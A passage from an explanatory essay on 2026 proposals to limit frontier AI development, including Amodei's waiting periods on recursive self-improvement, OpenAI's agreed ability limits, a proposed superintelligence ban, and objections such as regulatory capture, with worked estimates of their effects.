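OpenAI endorsed the statement as preparation for a time when AI development might move too fast. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the means for a slowdown must be built early, because it will be too late to build them once a slowdown is clearly necessary.

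Amodei went further in September by calling for a slowdown. The November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Under the speed limit, labs would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

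凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) explains that the wait is meant to give companies and regulators time to finish safety tests while capabilities are rising quickly. The timing makes sense because a flaw in a model that helps train its successor may be passed on to every later model. Anthropic may soon face this problem. Cotra quotes its securities filing, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

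Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and co-founder Greg Brockman want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The advantage over a fixed wait is that the delay depends on the safeguards, since a lab may finish testing a new model in 30 days or still not understand it after 90.

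Ability is difficult to measure. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which is calculated from how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Kaplan objected in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at research without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push labs to use more reinforcement learning.

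In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) in the magazine Reason.

The best argument for a ban on recursive self-improvement is that the other proposals rely on people noticing problems in time, and people may no longer understand the work if AI systems design their own successors. A ban would avoid that situation, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, so a ban based on it would cover nothing that any lab is known to do today. A ban that covered any AI that helps to build better AI would outlaw most of Anthropic's current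 way of working.

### The objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks's charge is most plausible where compliance costs every company about the same. If, for example, audits, tests and evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would pay half of it. OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay about 0.1% of their combined annual revenue, which Benaich puts at $105 billion. A law could avoid this disparity by exempting small developers.

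The wait is harder to classify because its effect depends on what a model has to be "much stronger" than. If the baseline is the best model anywhere, the wait mainly delays the leader and helps its rivals catch up. But if the baseline is each lab's own previous model, a follower that makes a big jump also has to wait, even though the leader already uses something better. This would help protect the leader's position.

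Anthropic has also given its critics some grounds for suspicion. A draft federal bill it had been circulating leaked in October, and 凤凰网 reports that Amodei has since admitted that the bill's provisions overriding state law were too broad. He now says that federal rules should mostly be a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to want that. A rule can serve Anthropic's interests and still be a good idea, so the charge of regulatory capture is more a reason to examine the plan's details than to reject it.

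Another objection is that American rules would slow only American labs. Amodei partly agrees, so the September plan called for both coordinating with China on safety and continuing export controls. These aims partly conflict, since China has less reason to accept inspections from a country that is restricting its chip supply. Benaich says the main practical questions are who can require a pause, what permits a restart and how anyone verifies compliance. No proposal yet answers all three in a way that competing governments have accepted.

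Some people think the limits would be too weak because a lab could keep doing research with its older model during a 60-to-90-day wait. Suppose the next model takes 180 days to build with the newest model's help, and the older one works half as fast. The lab would lose 30 days of progress during a 60-day wait and 45 during a 90-day wait, so the next model would take 210 to 225 days. That would reduce the lab's average speed by only 14% to 20%. If AI cut the original 180 days to 60, the same waits would reduce it by 33% to 43%. The limit would therefore have little effect at today's pace but more if development sped up, which is when Amodei most wants it.

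*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. The next Congress meets in January 2027 and would have to pass a law quickly for the proposals to bind labs before Benaich grades his prediction that October. A voluntary agreement could come sooner, but the labs disagree about outside evaluation and how much discretion each should keep.

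### What limits would do to the 26% and the contest

| Limit | Effect on the share of work AI leads | Effect on the contest Benaich predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Probably rises more slowly after each new model | The newest model might not be allowed to compete |
| Agreed limits on ability | Could keep rising while models stay below the limit | Work on small models could continue |
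| Ban on fully autonomous self-improvement | No direct effect, since none of the work is at level 5 | Might be illegal, depending on the definition |
| Ban on any AI that builds better AI | Falls towards zero | Illegal |
| Cap on research compute | Could rise or fall | Fewer processors to spare |

A slower pace of research wouldn't necessarily lower the AI-led share from 26%. If a lab moved staff and processors from capability research to safety research, the share might rise, because safety research was more AI-led in July. A cap on compute could lower the share without changing the work people do. If a lab's agents ran 35 extra experiments alongside 100 human-led tasks, and a cap cut the extra experiments to 10, the AI-led share would fall from 26% to 9%.

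Limits could also make the measure less reliable. If a law restricted level 4 work, a lab facing a penalty would have a strong reason to draw the subjective line between levels 3 and 4 in its own favour. It could have engineers approve each step of a job, whether or not they thought about it, and report the job as level 3. A fall in the AI-led share after such a law would therefore be weak evidence that people had taken back control.

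If the contest's trials had to begin by 1 July 2027, a 60-day wait would exclude any much stronger model finished after early May, and a 90-day wait would exclude any finished after early April. This assumes the rule covers experiments on small models. If it covers only work on a lab's next frontier model, the newest agents could still compete.

If limits made labs reluctant to hold such a contest and cut the chance of a fair trial from about a third to a tenth, the chance that the strict version of the prediction comes true would fall from about 10% to 3%, with the other midpoints unchanged. But limits could also make a trial more likely. A regulator deciding when to slow AI research would want to know whether agents can choose research better than people can, and evaluators inside the labs could check that both sides had the same compute. If that raised the chance of a fair trial to 60%,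 the estimate would be about 19%.
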